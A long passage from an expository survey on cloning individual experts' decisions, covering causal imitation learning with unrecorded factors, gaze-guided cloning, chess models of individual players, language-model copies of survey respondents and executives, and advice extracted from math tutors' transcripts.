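### When the driver knows more than the log

A driver may brake because she hears a horn that the cameras do not record. Pfrommer and colleagues note that this problem differs from that of a misleading dashboard light, because hiding inputs from the model cannot restore the missing sound.

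Suppose a researcher films a driver from a drone, and the footage doesn't show the brake lights of the car ahead of her. She brakes whenever those lights come on, which is in 10 percent of frames, and nothing else in the footage indicates when they are on. A clone that matches her habits as well as the footage allows will brake in a randomly chosen 10 percent of frames. It brakes as often as she does, but fails to brake in nine out of ten frames where she does. A clone that always takes the most probable action never brakes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a driving example to show that a clone can match how often the expert acts without getting the same results.

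Some gaps in the record do no harm, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), by Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim, examines which ones. The paper starts from a *causal diagram*, which has an arrow from each factor, recorded or not, to whatever it directly affects. The expert's performance is *imitable* if some policy that uses only the available inputs would produce the same distribution of outcomes however strong each arrow is. One of the paper's results is that a clone can match the expert's performance if it sees everything that directly influences the expert's action, which justifies ordinary cloning in that case.

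A weaker condition is also enough. A clone that copies the expert's choices from the record will do as well as the expert on average if, among cases that look identical in the record, the expert's choice gives no clue to how a case will turn out, apart from the effect of the choice itself.

This separates the two explanations for the insurance adjuster's denied claims. Her tiredness is unrelated to whether a claim is valid, so a clone that denies the same share of similar claims at random will be right as often as she is. But the unrecorded phone calls are relevant to whether a claim is valid, so if they explain her denials, the same clone will do worse than she did because it denies the wrong claims.

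*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the analysis to tasks with many decisions. It gives a test that determines whether an imitator with different sensors from the expert can match the expert's performance. The test requires the causal diagram, which Pfrommer and colleagues regard as a strong assumption. An engineer might be able to draw one for a car, but few insurers could do so for an adjuster.

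The gains can be large when the diagram is known. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) uses simulated mazes to compare methods that use every recorded input with versions that use only the inputs the diagram supports. When the hidden factors changed after training, the success rate of every method that used all the inputs fell to nearly zero, while the causal versions kept much more of their performance. But the causal version of plain cloning got considerably worse as the tasks became longer and more complex.

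Hidden knowledge causes a further problem for models that use their own earlier actions as input, as language models do. *Shaking the foundations* (Pedro Ortega and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem. Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two bridges is open and always takes that one, but the recordings have no sound. In the recordings, the north bridge is open whenever the car turns toward it. A clone without a radio can only guess which bridge is open. If it turns north and then treats that turn as if the driver had made it, it will conclude that the north bridge is certainly open, when the chance is still one in two. It may then drive at full speed toward a barrier.

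Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the clone's own actions as interventions, in the sense of the $do$ above. The driver's turn is evidence about the bridge because she had heard the radio. The clone had no such information when it turned, so it should update its estimate only from what it sees afterward, not from the turn itself.

### Recording what the expert attends to

Another approach is to record more information during the demonstration, particularly what the expert pays attention to. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian looks at the pedestrian and probably not at the dashboard.

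Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used an eye tracker to record where people looked while playing 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes and driving in CARLA for 71 minutes. They turned the gaze data into a map of each image, brightest where the person was looking and somewhat dimmer where the person had just looked or was about to look. During training, they added a penalty to the usual cloning objective whenever the network's strongest internal responses fell outside the bright areas. The finished clone doesn't need an eye tracker because the maps are used only in training.

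In games with the previous action printed on the screen as a misleading number, this raised scores by an average of 27.1 percent over plain cloning. Without the number, the gain was 13 percent. In the driving tests it was about 8 percent, on both familiar and new routes. In two of the 15 games with the number, the method made practically no difference. In two games studied more closely, it still worked reasonably well when only a fifth of the recordings included gaze.

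Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that gaze does not solve the copycat problem, in which the misleading cue is spread over time rather than located in one part of the image. They also assume that experts look at what matters to their decisions and ignore the rest, but people sometimes look at things out of habit and use what they hear. The tests measured scores, so they do not show that a clone trained with someone's gaze plays more like that person.

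Gaze data has also been used with robot arms. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that a robot trained with a modest amount of human gaze data outperformed one trained without it. *Gaze2Act* (2026) uses a person's gaze to guide the robot while it works, so it would not suit a clone meant to replace an absent expert. Software that records employees' screens and keystrokes usually misses gaze, because it stores what was on the screen but not which part the employee read.

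Experts can also point out what matters for a task. In *CIVIL* (2025), by Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, a teacher attaches small markers to the relevant objects and describes the task aloud while guiding a robot arm. The program blacks out everything else in the images, learns the task from what remains, and then trains another network to find the same features in ordinary images.

In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle too, while robots trained with five other methods did so less than 20 percent of the time. The comparison favors CIVIL somewhat, because it also received extra images of the block in random positions, with its location marked. CIVIL also did better than two other methods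 in four tasks with a real arm, including one in which a yellow cup had always stood behind the button the robot was meant to press.

Markers work well for a coffee cup because the teacher knows the cup matters. The insurance adjuster would probably not mark the name of her trusted repair shop, even though it strongly influences her. An eye tracker might record her glancing at it. The clone should use that cue only if the aim is to copy her rather than to decide claims well.

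### The same mistake in medicine

Medical records contain many signs that appear only after a doctor has acted. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) examined a program that had learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays paired with the conclusions in radiologists' reports. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain when they were X-rayed. The program recognized the condition much better in these patients than in those without a drain, who were still untreated and for whom a missed diagnosis would be most dangerous.

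## Chess players and the copying of mistakes

A computer can grade almost every move in a game of chess, while a hospital may never find out which of a doctor's decisions were mistakes. Chess engines, programs built to find the best move, have been stronger than any human since about 2005 and can estimate how much a move reduces a player's chance of winning. The website Lichess has recorded billions of games, including tens of thousands by some individual amateurs. Researchers can therefore test whether a clone of one player makes the same mistakes as that player.

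### Weak engines and human mistakes

Chess websites make engines beatable by limiting how many moves ahead they search. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this also makes them play like people. They ran 15 versions of the engine Stockfish on games between players rated from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on Lichess is about 1500, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. The versions chose the same move as the human 33 to 41 percent of the time. The strongest versions were the best at predicting even weak players' moves, which suggests that an engine can lose as often as a beginner without making the same mistakes.

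The researchers then used behavioral cloning on a large scale to build Maia, a set of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band. Each network predicts the next human move from the position and the last six moves by each side. It does not search ahead, because searching lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia correctly predicted 46 to 53 percent of moves, and each network did best on players rated close to its band. Maia was less accurate on blunders, or serious mistakes, than on good moves, but it still predicted blunders better than Leela, an engine that had learned by playing against itself.

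### From a rating band to one player

Players in the same band can go wrong in different ways. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, whose final version appeared in 2022, turned Maia into clones of 400 individual players. They excluded anyone with a professional title. For each player, they did the following:

1. They set aside 80 percent of the player's games for training and kept the rest for checking and testing.
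2. They started from the Maia network for players rated 1900, whatever the player's own rating. Starting from another band made little difference, but starting from random numbers was much worse.
3. They continued training on the player's own moves and let every layer of the network change, because freezing some layers lowered accuracy.
4. They stopped after 30,000 training steps, having made the adjustments ten times smaller at three points in the second half.

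This took about 40 minutes per player on one graphics processor. The table shows how often the models predicted a player's moves in games not used for training, excluding the first five moves by each side.

| Games the player had played | Closest rating-level Maia | Clone of the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
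| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the clone did worse than the rating-level model, probably because it fitted chance patterns in a small record. With enough games, it gained 4 to 5 points. It was still ahead of the rating-level model by the fifteenth move, when almost none of the positions had occurred in its training data, so the gain didn't come only from memorized positions.

### Recognizing a player by their blunders

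The clones also predicted moves of every quality better than the rating-level models did. To test how specific each clone was to its player, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 clones on 100 games by an unnamed player. The clone that predicted the most moves was the player's own 98.3 percent of the time. When they used only blunders, defined as moves that lowered the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points, the figure rose to 98.9 percent.

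This is good evidence that many blunders are systematic errors. If they were all random slips, a player's own clone would have no advantage in predicting them. However, some may be unsound opening moves that a player repeats from habit. When the first 15 moves by each side were excluded, the clones identified the player from 100 games only 55 percent of the time, based on all remaining moves, not just blunders. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), a related paper by the same group, treats recognition from memorized openings as less interesting than recognition from later moves, when players face new positions.

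Recognizing a player is also much easier than imitating one. Suppose the right clone predicts 55 percent of a player's moves and the wrong ones predict 50 percent. A hundred games contain about 4,000 of the player's moves, so the right clone should get about 2,200 right and each wrong one about 2,000. Chance typically shifts these totals by only about 30. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove a more cautious version of this. With $n$ players and a relative advantage of $\varepsilon$ for the right clone, $m$ moves are enough to identify the player with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

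$$m > \frac{24}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\ln n + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, because 55 is a tenth more than 50. For 400 players and a 90 percent chance of success, the formula gives just under 20,000 moves. A clone can therefore recognize a player almost perfectly while getting nearly half of that player's moves wrong.

### Clones from twenty games

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have done it. Its method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games. Maia4All builds on *Maia-2* (2024), which replaced the nine networks with a single, more accurate one. Maia-2 represents each skill level by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that adjusts how the network plays.

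Tang and colleagues trained the network further on players with long records, drawn equally from all skill levels, and gave each of them an embedding. For a new player, another network finds the most similar of these players and averages their embeddings. The program then adjusts only this average to fit the new player's moves.

With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5 to 53.2 percent, about the same gain as the earlier clones got from 5,000 games. With 500 games, it reached only 53.7 percent. Such a clone learns mostly from other people's games, and the player's own games mainly show which of those people the player resembles. Even so, 20 games were enough for the matching network to pick the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89 percent of the time.

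*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that models 47,864 players, using 256 numbers to represent each player's style. Its accuracy at predicting moves averaged 59.0 percent, compared with 54.4 percent without the style numbers, and ranged from 45 to 69 percent across players. The researchers also split individual players' games into batches and learned a style from each batch. Styles from the same player were much more similar than styles from different players, so the network had found habits that lasted from game to game.

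Some of these gains may come from capturing a player's strength rather than their style. The network without style numbers took only the board as input, so it could not adjust for strength. *Matilda* (2026), by Jason Carlson, notes that earlier work on individual players, including Maia4All, did not try to separate the two.

### World champions

Cloning works less well for the best players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues made a preliminary attempt with grandmasters and did not get the same gains, perhaps because grandmasters so often play nearly the best move. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) reports that adapting Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, raised average accuracy only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent.

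Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that matching moves is an incomplete test of style, because people vary their play. They instead group moves by how each one changes the board, then compare how often the player and the clone make each type. When they let the clones search ahead, accuracy at matching moves fell to 26.3 percent, but the mix of move types came closer to the player's. They warn that the search may have smoothed out the differences, so the closer mix is not strong evidence of a better copy.

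In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) cloned eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, and had the clones play one another. The training data left out all games between these eight players, so Hanna could compare the clones' games with 1,609 real ones. One method brought the clones' openings noticeably closer to the real ones, and of the 40,320 ways to match eight clones to eight players, the correct one fitted best. However, this method did not bring the clones' wins, draws and losses closer to the real results. A second method brought the results slightly closer but improved the match in openings less.

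Hanna's experiment is a poor test of whether the clones copy mistakes, because it used Stockfish to discourage bad moves. A move that gave away the equivalent of a pawn kept only about 14 percent of its original weight relative to the best candidate. This made the clones play more like grandmasters in general, but it also suppressed any weaknesses they had learned from a particular grandmaster.

### Why clones blunder too little

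Clones can make too few mistakes even without an engine's help. According to *Otter* (2026), a paper on another model of human chess, all such models underpredict blunders. Each particular blunder is rare, so the most probable move is usually a sensible one. This is the clean-up effect again, and here it makes the clone less faithful.

Some blunders look random only because the record leaves out their cause. The Maia researchers discarded moves that players made with less than 30 seconds left, and they gave their models no clock data. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, kept the hurried moves and trained two versions of a model, only one of which received the time remaining and the time spent on recent moves. Both versions use the design of Maia-3, a rating-level model from *Chessformer* (2026) that predicts about 57 percent of moves in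 its own test.

People who were badly short of time blundered in 11.6 percent of positions. In the same positions, the model with the clock blundered 11.4 percent of the time and the model without it 9.5 percent. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the model with the clock false readings that suggested plenty of time, its blunder rate in those positions fell to 9.0 percent. The model without the clock had learned an average of hurried and unhurried play, so it was also slightly too weak when players had time to think.

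These models copy players of a given rating, not individuals, but the same point applies to the insurance adjuster. Her denial late on a Friday looks like a random mistake when the files don't include times. If the files recorded when she made each decision, a clone could learn that she is harsher at the end of the week.

### How a model can outplay its teachers

A model trained on the games of many players can play better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues, who call this *transcendence*, trained three models on Lichess games, each limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data listed each game's moves as a line of text, without a board or the players' ratings. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish.

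The result depended on a setting called *temperature*, written $\tau$, which controls how strongly a model favors its likelier moves. If a model gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, it plays the move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays moves in proportion to their original probabilities, and near zero it almost always plays the most probable one. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

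Taking the most probable move works like a majority vote. Suppose two players face the same kind of position, and each finds the good move 40 percent of the time but otherwise makes a favorite mistake:

| Training data | Good move | Mistake X | Mistake Y | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 60% | 0% | X |
| Player B | 40% | 0% | 60% | Y |
| Both players equally | 40% | 30% | 30% | Good move |

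A model trained on both players always plays the good move at low temperature, even though neither player usually finds it. The players make different mistakes, so the good move is the most common one in their combined data. Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments canceled some of their individual errors in much the same way. Pooling helps only when people make different mistakes. If both players favored mistake X, it would make up 60 percent of the combined moves, and the model would always play it.

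Suppose player A finds the good move in a position 40 percent of the time but more often plays mistake X. A clone trained only on A's games has no other players' moves to make the good move more likely than X. At low temperature it plays X every time, so it does worse than A in that position.

After about 15 moves, most positions in real games have never occurred before, so there is no literal vote and the model has to treat similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues found that low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder decides the game.

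The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' choices were not varied enough, and in common positions their choices did vary less than those of the weaker groups. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it firmly. The researchers also stress that removing errors does not produce ideas beyond the reach of a human expert.

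### Chess and professional work

Chess is an easier test of cloning than most jobs because the aim is to win, so an engine can identify which of a player's habits are mistakes. No such engine exists for insurance claims, so it is unclear whether a habit that sets the adjuster apart from her colleagues is a bias or a skill.

The board also shows nearly everything needed to choose a good move, although the clock affects which move a person plays. The adjuster's files, by contrast, leave out phone calls that can change which decision is right.

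Her 1,000 claims are also far fewer than the roughly 200,000 decisions in 5,000 games. They are closer to the 800 or so decisions that Maia4All needs, but that method works because thousands of other people have left long records of the same game. An insurer would need similar records from many other adjusters, and most of the clone's behavior would come from those records.

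## Language-model copies of survey respondents

Like Maia4All, a large language model has already learned from many people, so a builder can try to copy another person without training a model. The builder puts text about the person into the prompt, the material the model receives before it answers, and tells the model to answer as that person would. Most careful measurements of such copies use surveys of the public, because researchers can easily ask a person and the copy the same questions.

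### A thousand interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 adults who roughly matched the makeup of the US population. Each spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script from an earlier sociology project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered participants' life stories, families, work and views on current issues. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

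The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, took part in five psychology experiments and played for real money in five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

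For each participant, the researchers built an "agent" by placing the whole transcript in the prompt of GPT-4o, then a leading model. The agents chose the same GSS answers as their participants 68.85 percent of the time. The participants themselves repeated their earlier answers only 81.25 percent of the time, so the researchers divided the agents' score by that figure:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

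The widely quoted figure of 85 percent accuracy is adjusted for how consistent people are in their own answers. The agents still gave the wrong answer to almost a third of the questions. Agents that received only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent on the same measure.

### What the adjusted score leaves out

Different people often give the same answers, so an agent can match someone fairly often without knowing anything about them. In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the agents with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions. The table gives the new results and two columns calculated from them.

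| How the answers were produced | Match with the person | Divided by the person's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Smaller model trained further on participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
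| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already earns an adjusted score of 0.75. The last column therefore starts from that floor. For the interview agents,

$$\frac{69.4 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} = 0.50$$

so the interview closed half the gap between a guess that ignores the individual and the individual's own consistency. Demographic facts closed almost none of it.

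A copy's accuracy can also exceed the person's own consistency. On claims like the insurance adjuster's 20 similar ones, a copy that always pays would match her 90 percent of the time, while she would match her own earlier decisions only 82 percent of the time. The copy's adjusted score would be 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that a copy is indistinguishable from the person.

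The interview agents' accuracy barely rose between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, although the newer model is far more capable. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ slightly, but it suggests that the interviews now limit accuracy more than the model does. The interviews contain direct answers to about one GSS question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. How participants spoke seems to matter little, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent when the researchers replaced each transcript with a bulleted summary of its facts.

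The economic games are closer to professional work because participants' choices had consequences. The two-hour interviews about people's lives and opinions did not help predict these choices, and apparently reveal little about how generous someone will be with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview agents missed people's choices by an average of 0.28, and agents that also had survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gives an error of 0.28. The choices were stable enough to predict better than this, since people's repeated choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21.

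### The Columbia twins

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing such copies, which they call digital twins. They had 2,058 Americans answer about 500 questions over four sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money, and included classic experiments on biases in judgment. The researchers then had a language model predict what each person did in the experiments and in a shopping task, given that person's other answers.

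The twins scored 71.7 percent and the people's own repeated answers scored 81.7 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives an adjusted score of about 88 percent, which is higher than the original result for the interview agents. But random guessing also scored high, at 59.2 percent, or 72 percent after the same adjustment, because the scoring rule gives partial credit for near misses.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from willingness to share a news article to views on hiring by algorithm. Most of the material was new, so the results were less likely to be in the model's training data. The main tests used GPT-4.1 and compared twins given all 500 answers with simpler alternatives.

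| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over the demographic facts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

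### High accuracy with low correlation

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, as a share of the scale:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\text{twin's answer} - \text{person's answer}|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that is one point off has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If eight of ten people choose 5, one chooses 4 and one chooses 6, a program that answers 5 for everyone is off by an average of 0.2 points and has an accuracy of about 0.97. But its answers can't be used to tell who chose 4 and who chose 6. Correlation across people measures whether twins give higher answers for people whose own answers are higher, and the program's answers show no such pattern because they never vary.

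Correlation can also improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics both answer 3, while twins built from all the answers give 3 and 5. Each twin is off by one point, but only the twins built from all the answers rank the two people correctly.

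The much higher correlations in the original interview study are not comparable with these. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's group calculated correlations across the questions one person answered, whereas the Columbia group calculated them across people for each question. Nearly everyone rates themselves higher on kindness than on picking quarrels, so a copy can reproduce the overall pattern of someone's answers by giving typical ones. For a clone of one professional, correlation across people is more informative because it reflects how that person differs from others.

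### Copies that resemble the model

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins' answers varied too little, with a narrower spread than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins relied on stereotypes, since their answers were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to those of the people they copied. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They leaned toward certain opinions, such as greater trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. They were also too rational and too well informed.

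Some of the clearest examples of twins being too rational come from the original dataset. Toubia and colleagues described a vaccine that carries a 5 percent risk of death but prevents a flu that carries a 10 percent risk. About 45 percent of people refused it, but only 4 percent of their twins did. When the researchers tested whether an irrelevant number would sway estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct number. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) reports a similar problem in twins built with Gemini and GPT-5-mini, which reasoned more deliberately than the people they copied.

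This goes beyond the clean-up effect, because a language model can use its own knowledge to correct a person's systematic errors. A twin of the insurance adjuster might assess older cars fairly, even if her files show that she doesn't, because the model has learned how to value them. That could improve the twin's performance while reducing its fidelity to her.

In the Columbia tests, Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their highest correlation, 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. They also trained a standard statistical program separately on each new question, using real answers from up to 650 participants, but its correlation still stayed below 0.29. The 500 answers therefore seem to contain little information about how people would respond in the new studies. Peng and colleagues add that behavior in studies like these is probably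 hard to predict in any case.

Park and colleagues checked for the same distortions in their revision. With Claude Opus 5.5, agents given only demographic facts matched the model's generic answers 75 percent of the time and the person's answers 61 percent of the time. Agents given the interview and survey answers matched the generic answers 64 percent of the time and the person's answers 73 percent of the time. Across eight measures of distortion, adding the interview and survey answers typically removed about half of the distortion, but it did not reduce the agents' excessive rationality in the economic games.

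The two groups' results are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Park's agents predicted attitudes, and the fuller prompts included the person's answers to other questions in the same survey. The Columbia twins had to predict responses in new experiments from answers about other things. Both sets of results fit the idea that a record helps when it closely resembles the task. (Three members of Park's group later cofounded Simile, which sells simulations of people. They had designed the study and collected the data before that.)

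### From the public to professionals

The participants in these studies were not exercising a trained skill, and most of the questions had no right answer. The scores therefore do not measure performance and cannot serve as estimates for a copy of a doctor or an engineer. The tendency to drift toward the model's usual answers is more likely to carry over to copies of professionals, since it comes from the model rather than from the people being copied.

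Professionals may be harder for a language model to copy. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a panel of physicians disagreed strongly about what to do in individual cases, with a typical split equivalent to about 72 percent against 28. Each language model nearly always repeated its own recommendation when given the same case ten times. The models were not imitating anyone in particular, but a copy of a physician in the minority would have to depart from an answer that the underlying model gives almost every time.

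*CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) is the largest test on professionals. It used 6,075 answers from chief financial officers (CFOs) of public companies, who rated their optimism about the American economy from 0 to 100 between 2002 and 2025. GPT-5.4 predicted each answer while playing the CFO of that company on that date. The individual answers had never been public, so the model could not have memorized them.

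The researchers compared different prompts on the same 3,594 answers. A company profile and a web search together explained about 10 percent of the variation. The CFO's own earlier answers alone explained 31 percent, and everything together explained 38 percent. Including the earlier answers also made the copies less alike, widening the spread of their answers from about a quarter of the real CFOs' spread to 90 percent of it.

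Explaining 38 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61, three times the Columbia figure. However, the model had access to the same person's earlier answers to the same question, and the correlation also reflects changes in the economy that affected everyone. The copies also tracked when a particular CFO became more or less optimistic than usual, so they were not just repeating old answers. They did much worse at predicting how fast CFOs expected their own companies' revenue to grow, explaining only 7 percent of the variation. Graham and colleagues note that CFOs know about pending orders and internal costs, which the model lacks. Such unrecorded information probably matters more for predicting a company's revenue than for predicting the national economy.

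The study measures how closely the copies match what CFOs say they expect. It does not test whether the CFOs were right or whether a copy would make the same investment decisions. It also suggests that a copy would go out of date, because its predictions depend on recent answers from the real person.

Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tried to test decisions more directly. His program collects a well-known expert's public essays, talks and interviews and turns them into a file of instructions for an AI agent. With files for four experts, the agent answered all 20 questions about obscure statements in the experts' public work, compared with at most 10 from memory. The test favored the files because the questions came from the same material. In short pieces of advice, AI judges could usually tell which of the four experts the agent was imitating, but they did at least as well when the model had written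 the profile from memory.

It was unclear whether the files changed the agent's judgment. In engineering tasks with planted problems, the agent found 94 to 97 percent of the problems with or without a file, which left almost no room for improvement. A copy may therefore sound like an expert and know the expert's published views without deciding cases as the expert would.

Kassis recommends testing the copy on decisions where the expert's known view differs from the model's usual answer. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, recommends using cases the person has also decided from comparable information, and comparing the copy with an assistant that knows the person's preferences. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) sets out such a test for judges. A model receives an anonymous profile based on a judge's past opinions and predicts how that judge will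 answer the main legal question in another case.

The most useful claims for testing the insurance adjuster's copy would be new ones where she and an ordinary language model disagree about whether to pay. If the copy matches her decisions on those claims more often than a copy built from a colleague's files does, it has learned something specific to her.

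## Math tutors and support agents

A language model can also read records of skilled work and write advice on how to do it. A company could then collect know-how for new employees without interviewing anyone. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried this with math tutors in 2026 and concluded that a model had explained the experts' skill better than the experts had. An earlier study followed customer-support agents who used a tool trained on their company's past chats. Both projects pooled many people's records, so they are evidence about skilled workers as a group.

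### Advice from interviews and from transcripts

*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes 700 text exchanges from an online tutoring service for children in first to fifth grade, in which a child makes a mistake and a novice tutor replies. Experienced math teachers then wrote the replies they would have given. In one exchange, a child thought Mike would have 10 cookies left after eating 3 of his 4. The tutor praised the attempt and awarded a point for it, while the teacher suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

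Wang and colleagues used cognitive task analysis to find out how teachers choose a reply. They met regularly with two teachers, went through the teachers' replies, and asked what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The resulting framework has three decisions, each with a list of options: what kind of error the child made, which strategy to use, and what the strategy is for. For instance, a teacher might decide that the child guessed, and simplify the question to help the child understand the method. Two other teachers tried the framework and found it suited the way they worked.

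Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared this framework with advice written by the language model GPT-4o. They gave the model 320 of the exchanges, each with the novice's reply and the teacher's, and asked it to extract the teachers' thinking as a series of steps. A typical result had eight steps:

1. Identify the mistake.
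2. Acknowledge the child's effort.
3. Explain the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give an example.
6. Encourage another try.
7. Check that the child has understood.
8. End with praise.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write two other kinds of advice. It based the first on the same exchanges but had to use three steps, like the teachers' framework. It wrote the second from general knowledge, without any exchanges.

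In the first test, GPT-4o itself replied to 122 new mistakes, with each kind of advice and without any. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human they sounded, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They repeated the whole process ten times.

The second test used people with no experience of tutoring math. They read one kind of advice, or none, saw three examples of teachers' replies, and then replied to five children's mistakes. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people, for a total of 456. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers measured how far each reply fell short of a teacher's reply to the same mistake.

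| Source of the advice | Model's replies: gain over no advice | Novices' replies: points below the teachers |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0.84 |
| Model's general knowledge | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Interviews with teachers | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Transcripts, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Transcripts, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Teachers' own replies | 0.04 | 0 |

The unrestricted advice from transcripts beat the advice from interviews by 0.246 points in the first test. In the second, it narrowed the gap between novices and teachers by 0.517 points more than the interview advice did. Novices who read the transcript advice scored about as well as the teachers, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that they were equally good.

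### Checking the scores

A model that grades its own replies might favor them, so Cho and colleagues asked eight people who had tutored math to rate 40 of the replies. Their average ratings ranked the replies much as GPT-4o's scores did, with a correlation of .71. The correlation was higher for caring (.79) than for usefulness (.54). But 40 replies, spread over all the conditions, are too few to show whether people would also prefer the advice from transcripts to that from interviews.

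The main results held when Grok 4 Fast, a model from a different company, rescored both tests. The researchers then repeated the whole first test with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With both models, the advice from transcripts again beat the advice from interviews, but it did not differ significantly from the advice written from general knowledge. The older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku did no better with advice it had extracted from the transcripts than with no advice.

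So only the GPT-4o results give clear evidence that the transcripts added to the model's general knowledge of teaching. Even for GPT-4o, general knowledge alone produced 0.43 points of the 0.72-point gain over no advice.

### Was it tacit knowledge?

Cho and colleagues conclude that their findings support Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. The interviews with surgeons showed that experts leave out a great deal when asked, but this does not mean that the model found what the teachers had left out.

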